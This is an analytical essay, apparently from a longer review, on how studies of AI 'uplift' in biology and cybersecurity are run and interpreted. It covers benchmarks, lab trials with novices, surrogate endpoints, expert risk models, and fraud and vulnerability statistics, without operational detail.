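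AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem for which both groups received the key published paper. People with AI scored 0.534 and those without it 0.582. The researchers think the paper removed most of the need to search, which is where AI would have helped. Technical problems, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models, make this result less reliable. If their explanation is right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on what the control group starts with, and an attacker who already has the right paper would gain less from AI than participants in this study did on average.

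### Biologists writing protocols

In 2024, OpenAI and RAND each published a study of whether AI helped people plan biological attacks or find information for them. Neither study involved laboratory work. AI companies have since run similar trials with trained biologists and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders used a 96-point scheme that included 18 critical errors, each of which would make the whole procedure fail.

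The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet. They averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But people who used an even older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in a previous trial. That group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with groups this small, the difference between the two older models could easily be due to chance.

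Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical errors. Since one critical error is enough to ruin the procedure, the average number of them can fall by a third without producing any more working protocols. The number of errors is itself a surrogate, and it may improve for a long time before the outcome changes. Once it is close to zero, a small further improvement could change the outcome a lot. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical errors as notable.

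The model also wrote five protocols by itself, using software tools. They averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists' protocols, so the biologists seem to have added little. But according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert baseline of 0.221. Someone who knew only those two scores might have expected biologists with the model to write a working protocol.

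Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to probe the model and grade its help from 0 to 4. The median grade was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Several independently reported that the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might only seem true because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, novices' opinions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for measuring what they produce.

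Later system cards report more capable models but also rely heavily on expert judgement and tests without users. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. It does not think the model has the capabilities needed for novel weapons. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new biology tests in OpenAI's card for that model. In one, the model must predict which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support. In another it must invent methods in computational biology, and in a third it must carry out simulated laboratory work. None of the three involves a human user, so they belong on the lowest rung of the ladder.

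### Eight weeks at the bench

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers then set out to test whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, and their project became the virus trial by Hong and colleagues. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of these researchers (METR, 2026).

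*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, in which ten employees with no experience of biology laboratories attempted a common laboratory task with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. It distinguishes "knowledge-based uplift", which a written test can measure, from "real uplift" in what someone can do by hand. The pilot was large enough to try out the method, but ten people are far too few to measure a difference of any ordinary size.

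Hong and colleagues recruited their 153 participants around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked.

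Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers divided them into groups. The AI group could then use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the work didn't know who was in which group. Two couriers collected samples labelled with secret codes, and the laboratory assessed samples from both groups together.

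Only nine people completed the core sequence, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems about right, but the result gives very little information about whether there was a moderate one.

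The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of making predictions, forecast 27% and 12%. Both pairs of figures were far too high, and the work was harder for novices than either group expected. But both pairs also imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, which the trial didn't rule out, since the interval for the risk ratio extends up to 2.62.

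### Faster progress, but few finishers

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on each of the five tasks separately. The AI group had the higher success rate in four. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But people who are doing badly may stop coming, and AI may affect who does badly, so comparing everyone who was randomised is more reliable.

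Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. The model predicts that, on a typical task of this kind, a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as one without it. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main comparison, although it uses much more of the data.

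A comparison with the written study gives some idea of how much uplift is lost between written tasks and laboratory work. Both studies tested novices using models from around mid-2025. AI multiplied the success rate by about 3.5 on written tasks and by about 1.4 in the laboratory. However, the studies used different tasks and participants, and a single pair of results is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a newer model.

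Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who falls behind early also counts against their group at all the later steps. A model that takes this into account puts the probability that AI helped people to get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

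How far people get in a task is only a surrogate for whether they finish it. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to succeed eventually, which is plausible if they only ran out of time. But in the DNA assembly task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, and fewer of them finished. If the trial had stopped at the second-last step, it would have shown an advantage that disappeared by the end.

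### Bad advice

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later, more detailed analysis of the DNA task by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. To succeed, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a suitable way to join them, and then join them correctly by hand. The first two steps need only a computer, so AI should have been most useful there.

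In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 made the right product. The other 44 may have failed at the laboratory work, or some may have used the wrong pieces, since many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to find out what people had used in their final attempt.

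| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Did not request materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So more people failed because they had the wrong plan (31) than because they could not carry out a good one (17). Transcripts of the conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice, which Hong and colleagues had also noticed. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

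The 41% may exaggerate what good advice would achieve. The people who arrived at a workable plan may have been more capable, in which case they would have done better at the bench than the rest even if everyone had the same plan. Comparing patients in a drug trial by a surrogate that nobody assigned at random raises the same problem. Counting only the final attempt may also attribute to bad advice some failures that began with mistakes at the bench, because someone who had the right plan, made a mistake carrying it out and then switched to a wrong plan would count as having had the wrong plan.

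Even so, the analysis makes it hard to attribute the result mainly to a lack of manual skill. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Those who succeeded would still have had to produce the virus to complete the core sequence, but twice as many successes in this task would have changed how people interpreted the trial.

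According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants. They also answer poorly written questions better, which matters because novices write a lot of them.

### Do benchmarks overstate the help, or did the trial understate it?

One possible explanation for the gap is that benchmarks exaggerate how much AI helps novices. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details those are, or what to ask next when an experiment fails. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group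 became more convinced that it would have helped.

Experienced researchers seem to have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Some benchmarks may also leave out the messiest parts of the work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks often use images and charts selected for scientific papers, while laboratory staff deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

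Alternatively, the trial may underestimate what later models, or people with more practice, could do. Participants had four hours of training, and some hardly used AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model identify the problem. GPT-5 became available only in August, when the trial was more than half over. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

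The evidence about practice is mixed. People who used AI more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This may suggest that heavy use is not enough, but the amount of use was not randomized, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The amount someone types is also a crude measure of how well they use a model.

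The case for a larger effect with newer models is stronger because it depends on specific errors that researchers have linked to specific failures. It still requires inferring what a person will do from what a model writes, and that inference was too optimistic in the medical study. The inference is better founded here because the test concerns the decision at which dozens of participants went wrong, and correcting it would have removed a known obstacle. An overall score on a virology benchmark can rise without removing any obstacle that novices face.

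Newer models still have weaknesses that would matter in the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real points in laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints were enough to show that they often had the knowledge to choose correctly. Unlike an expert, a novice usually couldn't supply such a hint. However, these were research decisions in drug discovery and genomics, where the right next step is less settled than in a standard procedure that thousands of people have carried out.

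Both interpretations can be true. Benchmarks overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, by a large margin in the medical study and probably by a good deal in the laboratory. A moderate benefit in laboratory work from the models of late 2026 now looks more likely than the original trial suggested, and a large one is possible. A similar trial with current models would be much better evidence than a further rise in benchmark scores. It would need easier tasks, more participants or more time, so that enough of the control group finished for a difference to be detectable.

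Even a clear result would apply only to people who are given a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would have to get the equipment and materials before AI could help with the first experiment.

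## From laboratory success to a biological attack

No experiment can follow people from laboratory success to an attack and its victims, but researchers can still assess how likely each of the four Prentice conditions is to hold. Here the treatment Z is access to AI, the surrogate S is success at a laboratory task, and the true endpoint T is harm from a biological attack.

| Condition | What it means here | Evidence |
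|---|---|---|
| Z affects S | AI helps people do the laboratory task | Partly shown |
| Z affects T | AI changes the amount of harm from attacks | Unobserved |
| S is associated with T | People who can do the task are more likely to cause harm | Disputed |
| T is independent of Z given S | Among people who do equally well on the task, AI makes no further difference to harm | Implausible |

### Whether AI changes task success

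AI clearly helps people with written work in biology, and it probably gave novices some help in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. AI companies also run smaller trials in which people write a laboratory protocol with or without a model. In Anthropic's trials, listed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a threshold. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, such results contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But a protocol with twice the score isn't twice as likely to work, and the trials are small and were reported without confidence intervals.

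The size of the uplift also depends on what the control group can use. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that instead compared a new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Novices used the models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The developer concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift", but noted that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, which are reasons to doubt any firm conclusion. Comparing two models also doesn't measure how much either adds to ordinary internet search. If each new model only has to be about as helpful as the last, small increases can add up to a large total uplift without any model failing the test.

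One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. The 16 interviewees, whose 16 studies included six on biology, described other ways the treatment and control conditions can change. While one team was designing a cybersecurity study, the model it planned to use began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Participants in the control group can also cheat, since someone limited to internet search can open a chatbot at home, while a patient on placebo can rarely get the trial drug. Some researchers block the relevant sites, and others offer an amnesty at the end so that participants will admit to using AI.

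Even a perfectly run trial might measure the wrong thing. An interviewee complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how users would perform after that practice, particularly if it can't withdraw the model later.

### Why nobody has observed an effect on harm

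Biological attacks are rare and seldom kill anyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review that counted 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters were fatal, killing five people. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The counts depend on what qualifies as an incident, but neither includes anything like a deliberate epidemic.

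Waiting for more data won't help much. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several specified capabilities. If both figures are right, the chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one. A decade without one is likely in both cases, so it would be very weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

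Even an attack might not settle whether uplift measured in studies predicts real-world harm. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* predicts that the first people to misuse AI for an attack will already be almost capable of one and will get only a little help from AI. Investigators would then have to work out whether the attackers would have succeeded without it. The investigation of the anthrax letters took years, even though AI was not involved.

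Companies can look for attempts before they lead to harm, for instance by monitoring how people use their models. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about misuse: whether an AI system could do something harmful at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. Uplift trials address the second question. Evidence of actual use comes from monitoring, investigations and incident databases, and it's incomplete because people planning an attack try to hide what they're doing.

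### Whether laboratory skill is what holds attackers back

Participants in an uplift trial don't go on to carry out attacks, so the trial can't show whether those who succeed are more dangerous than those who fail. That depends on what stops people who want to cause harm. If most of them fail for lack of laboratory skill, acquiring it should make them much more dangerous, but it matters less if they fail for other reasons.

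Many experts think skill is a serious obstacle, because much of it is tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) writes that adapting a known experiment to a new laboratory takes a lot of trial and error, and that some experts say new students need months to carry out a protocol, even with supervision. But Righetti also writes that much of the literature on tacit knowledge draws on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that kits, simpler protocols and videos have since made some of the work easier. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still calls limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill significant barriers for non-experts.

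In October 2026 several scientists at SecureBio replied that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak place these skills on a spectrum, from basic manual techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years to learn. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills, which students and hobbyists regularly learn, and that security officials who count on attackers' inexperience are relying on a weak defence.

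Their distinction is useful, and the trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports it. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but only about one in 15 completed the three core tasks. Learning single techniques quickly was therefore not enough for most of them to finish a project alone. Jia and colleagues cite university students as evidence that many people acquire these skills, but students usually have a teacher. The reanalysis of the DNA task also complicates the argument for a barrier, because more people in the AI group failed with a wrong plan than with a workable one. A better model can explain in writing which plan to choose. Tacit skill therefore looks like a real barrier, but a lower one than the trial's headline result suggests.

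Volunteers also differ from attackers in how long they will keep trying. Righetti used a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how many potential attackers would persist for a given time and how likely they would be to succeed. Among science graduates without AI, about 63% of the predicted successes came from people who would work at it for at least a year, although few would persist that long. An eight-week trial can't observe such long efforts. It may be more informative about the larger number who would give up after a few months. AI would have to help those people quickly to raise the overall success rate by much.

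The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons before turning to sarin, a nerve gas. Those failures are consistent with skill being the main obstacle, but we can't settle the dispute from a single programme, because it doesn't show how often other groups would fail or whether better technical advice would have been enough.

### How AI could change harm outside the measured task

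The last Prentice condition would require AI to affect harm only through success at the laboratory task. But someone who succeeds at the task with AI's help may also use AI to choose a more dangerous pathogen, obtain materials or avoid detection. AI might also affect whether people attempt an attack at all. Righetti notes that it could lower the cost of an attack, increase motivation, or make people more aware of bioterrorism.

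Other effects would reduce harm. Outside trials that switch off safeguards, users may meet refusals or lose their accounts, and someone who relies on bad advice may waste months. Doctors and public health agencies can also use AI, which might reduce deaths if an attack happened.

So laboratory uplift could overstate or understate the effect on harm, and even a true absence of uplift would not rule out an increase.

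In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism of the early evidence. They reviewed four studies of whether language models helped people gather information or plan an attack. One had no internet-only control group, two found no significant uplift, and the fourth reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge it. Peppin and colleagues also found no empirical study that linked better access to information to the later stages of an attack. They concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk, and called for research on the whole chain of events.

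Their conclusion about uplift is out of date, since later studies have found large effects on written tasks. Their complaint that nobody has studied how information leads to harm is still largely right, although Hong and colleagues have extended the evidence to laboratory work. But the same gap means we can't be confident that the effect is small.

### Expected harm, one factor at a time

A simple way to study the whole chain is to divide expected harm into four factors:

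expected harm = number of potential actors × chance that each attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attack

An uplift trial measures only part of one factor.

| Factor | What a laboratory uplift trial measures | How else AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential actors | Nothing | Lower the cost, so that more people could afford to try |
| Chance of attempting | Nothing | Make an attack seem more feasible, or deter people through monitoring |
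| Chance of success | Laboratory success, with materials provided and no need for secrecy | Help with planning and evasion, or refuse to help |
| Harm per success | Nothing | Help attackers choose a pathogen, or help doctors respond |

If AI multiplies each factor by some amount, expected harm changes by the product of those amounts. Suppose a trial correctly finds that AI raises the chance of success by 40%. With that same trial result, expected harm rises by a factor of 2.8 if AI also doubles the number of attempts, but falls by 30% if safeguards and monitoring halve the number of attempts.

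The chance of success depends on several steps, and a modest improvement at each can produce a large one overall. If a project has five independent steps and people pass each one 30% of the time, the chance of passing all five is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. If AI raises the pass rate at each step to 42%, the chance becomes 0.42<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.3%, which is 5.4 times as high. That improvement at each step is close to the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. But the uncertainty in their estimate, which had an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, also compounds across steps. Applying the lower figure to all five steps would cut overall success by more than three quarters, and applying the upper one would multiply it by more than 120.

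If there is also a sixth step that AI doesn't help with and that only one person in 1,000 passes, AI raises the overall chance of success from about 2.4 in a million to 13 in a million. The chance is still 5.4 times as high, so one person could truthfully report that increase and another could say that almost nobody would succeed with or without AI. Whether the change matters depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success would cause. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill 2.5 million people. If every success led to such an epidemic, the extra 11 chances in a million would add about 27 expected deaths per attempt.

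Real steps aren't independent, because someone who is good at one is often good at the next. In the extreme case, the same 30% of people would pass all five steps without AI, and the same 42% would pass all five with it. Overall success would then be far more common than if the steps were independent, but AI would increase it by a factor of only 1.4. Several reviewers of Righetti's work similarly argued that attackers who manage the laboratory work are probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely to manage the rest. Righetti therefore raised the estimate of their success outside the laboratory, to 50% according to the text but 26% according to the accompanying table.

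A step may also be less of a bottleneck than it seems if there are several ways to get past it. Someone with three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 27% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and treat two of them this way, though they say experts disagree about how interchangeable the routes are. They also expect laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design to weaken barriers that are now mainly physical or practical. A hard step that AI can't help with is a good reason for low estimates today, but someone has to keep checking whether it's still hard.

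### How risk models turn scores into probabilities

Quantitative risk models put numbers on these factors. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed at the research organisation SaferAI and tested on cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, break it into steps, and use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then have to connect each step to a measurement of what AI can do. They mostly use benchmarks, because uplift studies are expensive and soon go out of date.

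Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely a given kind of attacker with that system would be to get through the step. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the attacker's probability of success. They provide a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them into a distribution for the total risk. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

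Experts supply this curve, whereas in a medical validation researchers would estimate it from trials that had measured both endpoints. Murray and colleagues checked one cybersecurity expert's attention by falsifying three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one person, in a field with plenty of incidents to compare against. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), warns that experts who review a finished model may shift their own estimates towards it. The method also does not account for the possibility that more people will attempt attacks once success becomes more likely, so its estimates could be too low.

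Righetti's model addresses a narrower case, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped people draw up workable attack plans, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The ranges overlap a great deal. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they had seen Righetti's estimates, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

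Righetti's scenario raises success rates and also doubles the share of people without a biology doctorate who would try to make a virus. Multiplying the central estimates gives a rise in risk from 0.17% to 1.4%, slightly more than in the full simulation. If attempt rates stayed the same, the risk would reach only about 0.8%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on an assumption about motives, which a laboratory trial can't test.

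Researchers can also ask forecasters how a trial result would change their estimates of real-world risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the trial by Hong and colleagues and about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. They then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold effect on the surrogate roughly doubled the forecast for the true endpoint.

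The effect is smaller partly because the outbreak could also come from an accident at a professional laboratory, and helping novices would hardly change that risk. The estimates also varied widely. Before the forecasters learned the trial's actual result, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Afterwards, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their forecasts for future trials also moved closer together, but this could be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts, and it doesn't show that they became more accurate. The superforecasters had predicted the trial better than the virologists, but that doesn't mean they are better at predicting outbreaks.

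### Novices or experts

Researchers also disagree about whom to study. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small success rate among them could produce many capable people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model sooner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for the same reason, people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices.

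Righetti assumes that about 150,000 people in the world have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to make an attempt, compared with 20 million science graduates. In the model, the doctorate holders are 20 times as likely to be able to make a virus without AI, and ten times as likely to try once they can. Multiplying the central estimates puts their share of the risk without AI at about 70%. With AI, their share falls to less than a fifth, because so many graduates become capable. If this is roughly right, a trial with experts is more informative about the danger now, and one with novices about how much it could grow. However, the estimates of who would try are among the least certain in the model.

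Novices are easier to study because they all start with little experience. Experts differ so much that a small trial could easily put the better ones in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order. They also have good reason to study people between novices and experts, who have some laboratory training but lack part of what an attack would require. Such people can use advice better than novices can and still have something to gain from it. They also resemble the people whom SecureBio expects to misuse AI first.

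### Why trial-level validation is unavailable

Larger uplift trials would give a better estimate of the effect on laboratory success, but trial-level validation also needs measured effects on harm. Suppose researchers ran a large trial for each of the next 20 leading models and recorded deaths from biological attacks after each release. If no attack occurred, the observed effect on harm would be zero for every model, whether AI had left the annual risk unchanged or raised it from 0.3% to 1.5%. If an attack did occur, researchers still couldn't isolate the effect of each model, because people would have had access to many models at once and there would be no comparable world without them.

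Researchers can validate the early steps between a benchmark result and an attack by testing whether benchmarks help to predict what people can do in a laboratory. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. A few large laboratory trials would show which benchmark results go with better performance by people, and developers could then run those benchmarks on every new model. This could save a great deal of money, because a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large uplift study costs millions.

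The rest of the prediction would still depend on judgement. As Anterola and colleagues point out, nobody has observed the full chain of a sophisticated biological attack, so a model of it can't be tested against real outcomes. Experts can refine their estimates and give ranges, but they can't check whether the ranges are wide enough.

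## Cyberattacks and fraud, where harm can be counted

Cyberattacks and online fraud happen every day, so researchers can check predictions about them in a way they can't for biological attacks. Much of the harm can also be measured in money. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts AI will increase damage tenfold. If yearly losses then stay the same, its developers know they should review the model.

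Researchers lack a control group, because once a company releases an AI model, criminals everywhere can try to use it. Victims seldom find out whether the criminals used one. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

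A real effect can also be too small to notice in total losses. Suppose criminals who use AI account for 5% of fraud losses, and a better model doubles what they steal. Total losses would rise by only 5%. If losses normally go up or down by 20% from year to year, nobody could see the effect without knowing which frauds involved AI.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both abilities. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found clear support only for the leap in writing exploits.

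Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Claims that the two models were equally good relied either on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored too close to the maximum for a difference to show.

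No public benchmark for finding software flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to companies that used the model to check their software, so they were searching much harder than before. They might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model.

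The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter. That could still save people a lot of time.

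Most of this evidence comes from tests of models working alone. In biology, such results are the furthest from actual harm, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. In computer crime, the model can do much of the work itself, so its score may be closer to the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, it completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

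However, Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This uncertainty probably matters less for ordinary crime, where many victims are poorly defended, than for an attack on a large bank.

### From a click to a loss

Researchers can measure outcomes closer to real harm when they study fraud than when they study biological attacks. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. A researcher can randomly assign staff to get a message written by a person or by AI, and count the clicks. Nobody loses money, which makes the experiment ethical but also means a click is a surrogate for a loss.

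Suppose 10% of people click on the human-written message and 20% click on the AI-written one. Losses double only if the extra people who click are as likely to hand over money as the others. They may be more careful, and become suspicious when someone asks for a payment even though a well-written message fooled them at first. Banks also stop some payments. But a criminal could also use AI to keep talking to victims after they click, and the trial would not measure that.

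The trial also fixes the number of messages, whereas criminals choose how many to send. If AI messages work as well as human ones but cost a tenth as much, the trial shows no uplift, yet a criminal with the same budget can send ten times as many. Losses could rise a good deal, though not necessarily tenfold, because people would get used to the messages and filters would catch more of them.

Even the official totals can be misleading. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The total paid equals the number of attacks, times the share of victims who pay, times the average payment. If attacks rise by half while the share who pay falls from 40% to 20%, perhaps because more firms keep good backups, total payments fall by a quarter, assuming the average payment stays the same. A hospital that refuses to pay may still be unable to treat patients for days. Fraud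 totals depend on victims reporting it, so a campaign that encourages reporting can raise the total even if fraud hasn't increased.

### Twice as many flaws

Software flaws have a more detailed public record. People who find one can register it in a shared catalogue, where it receives a CVE number. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new entries for the year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The firm believed that researchers had found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit was stable at about 1.4%.

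It is tempting to conclude that all this searching has made no difference to attackers. But a constant share of a total that doubles is a number that doubles. Cornelißen gives figures for both years from another counter, CVE.ICU, which recorded 48,150 flaws in 2025 and 97,664 by 14 November 2026. If attackers exploited 1.4% in both years, the numbers would be

2025: 0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 674

2026: 0.014 × 97,664 ≈ 1,367

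For the number to have stayed at 674, the share would have had to fall to about 0.7%.

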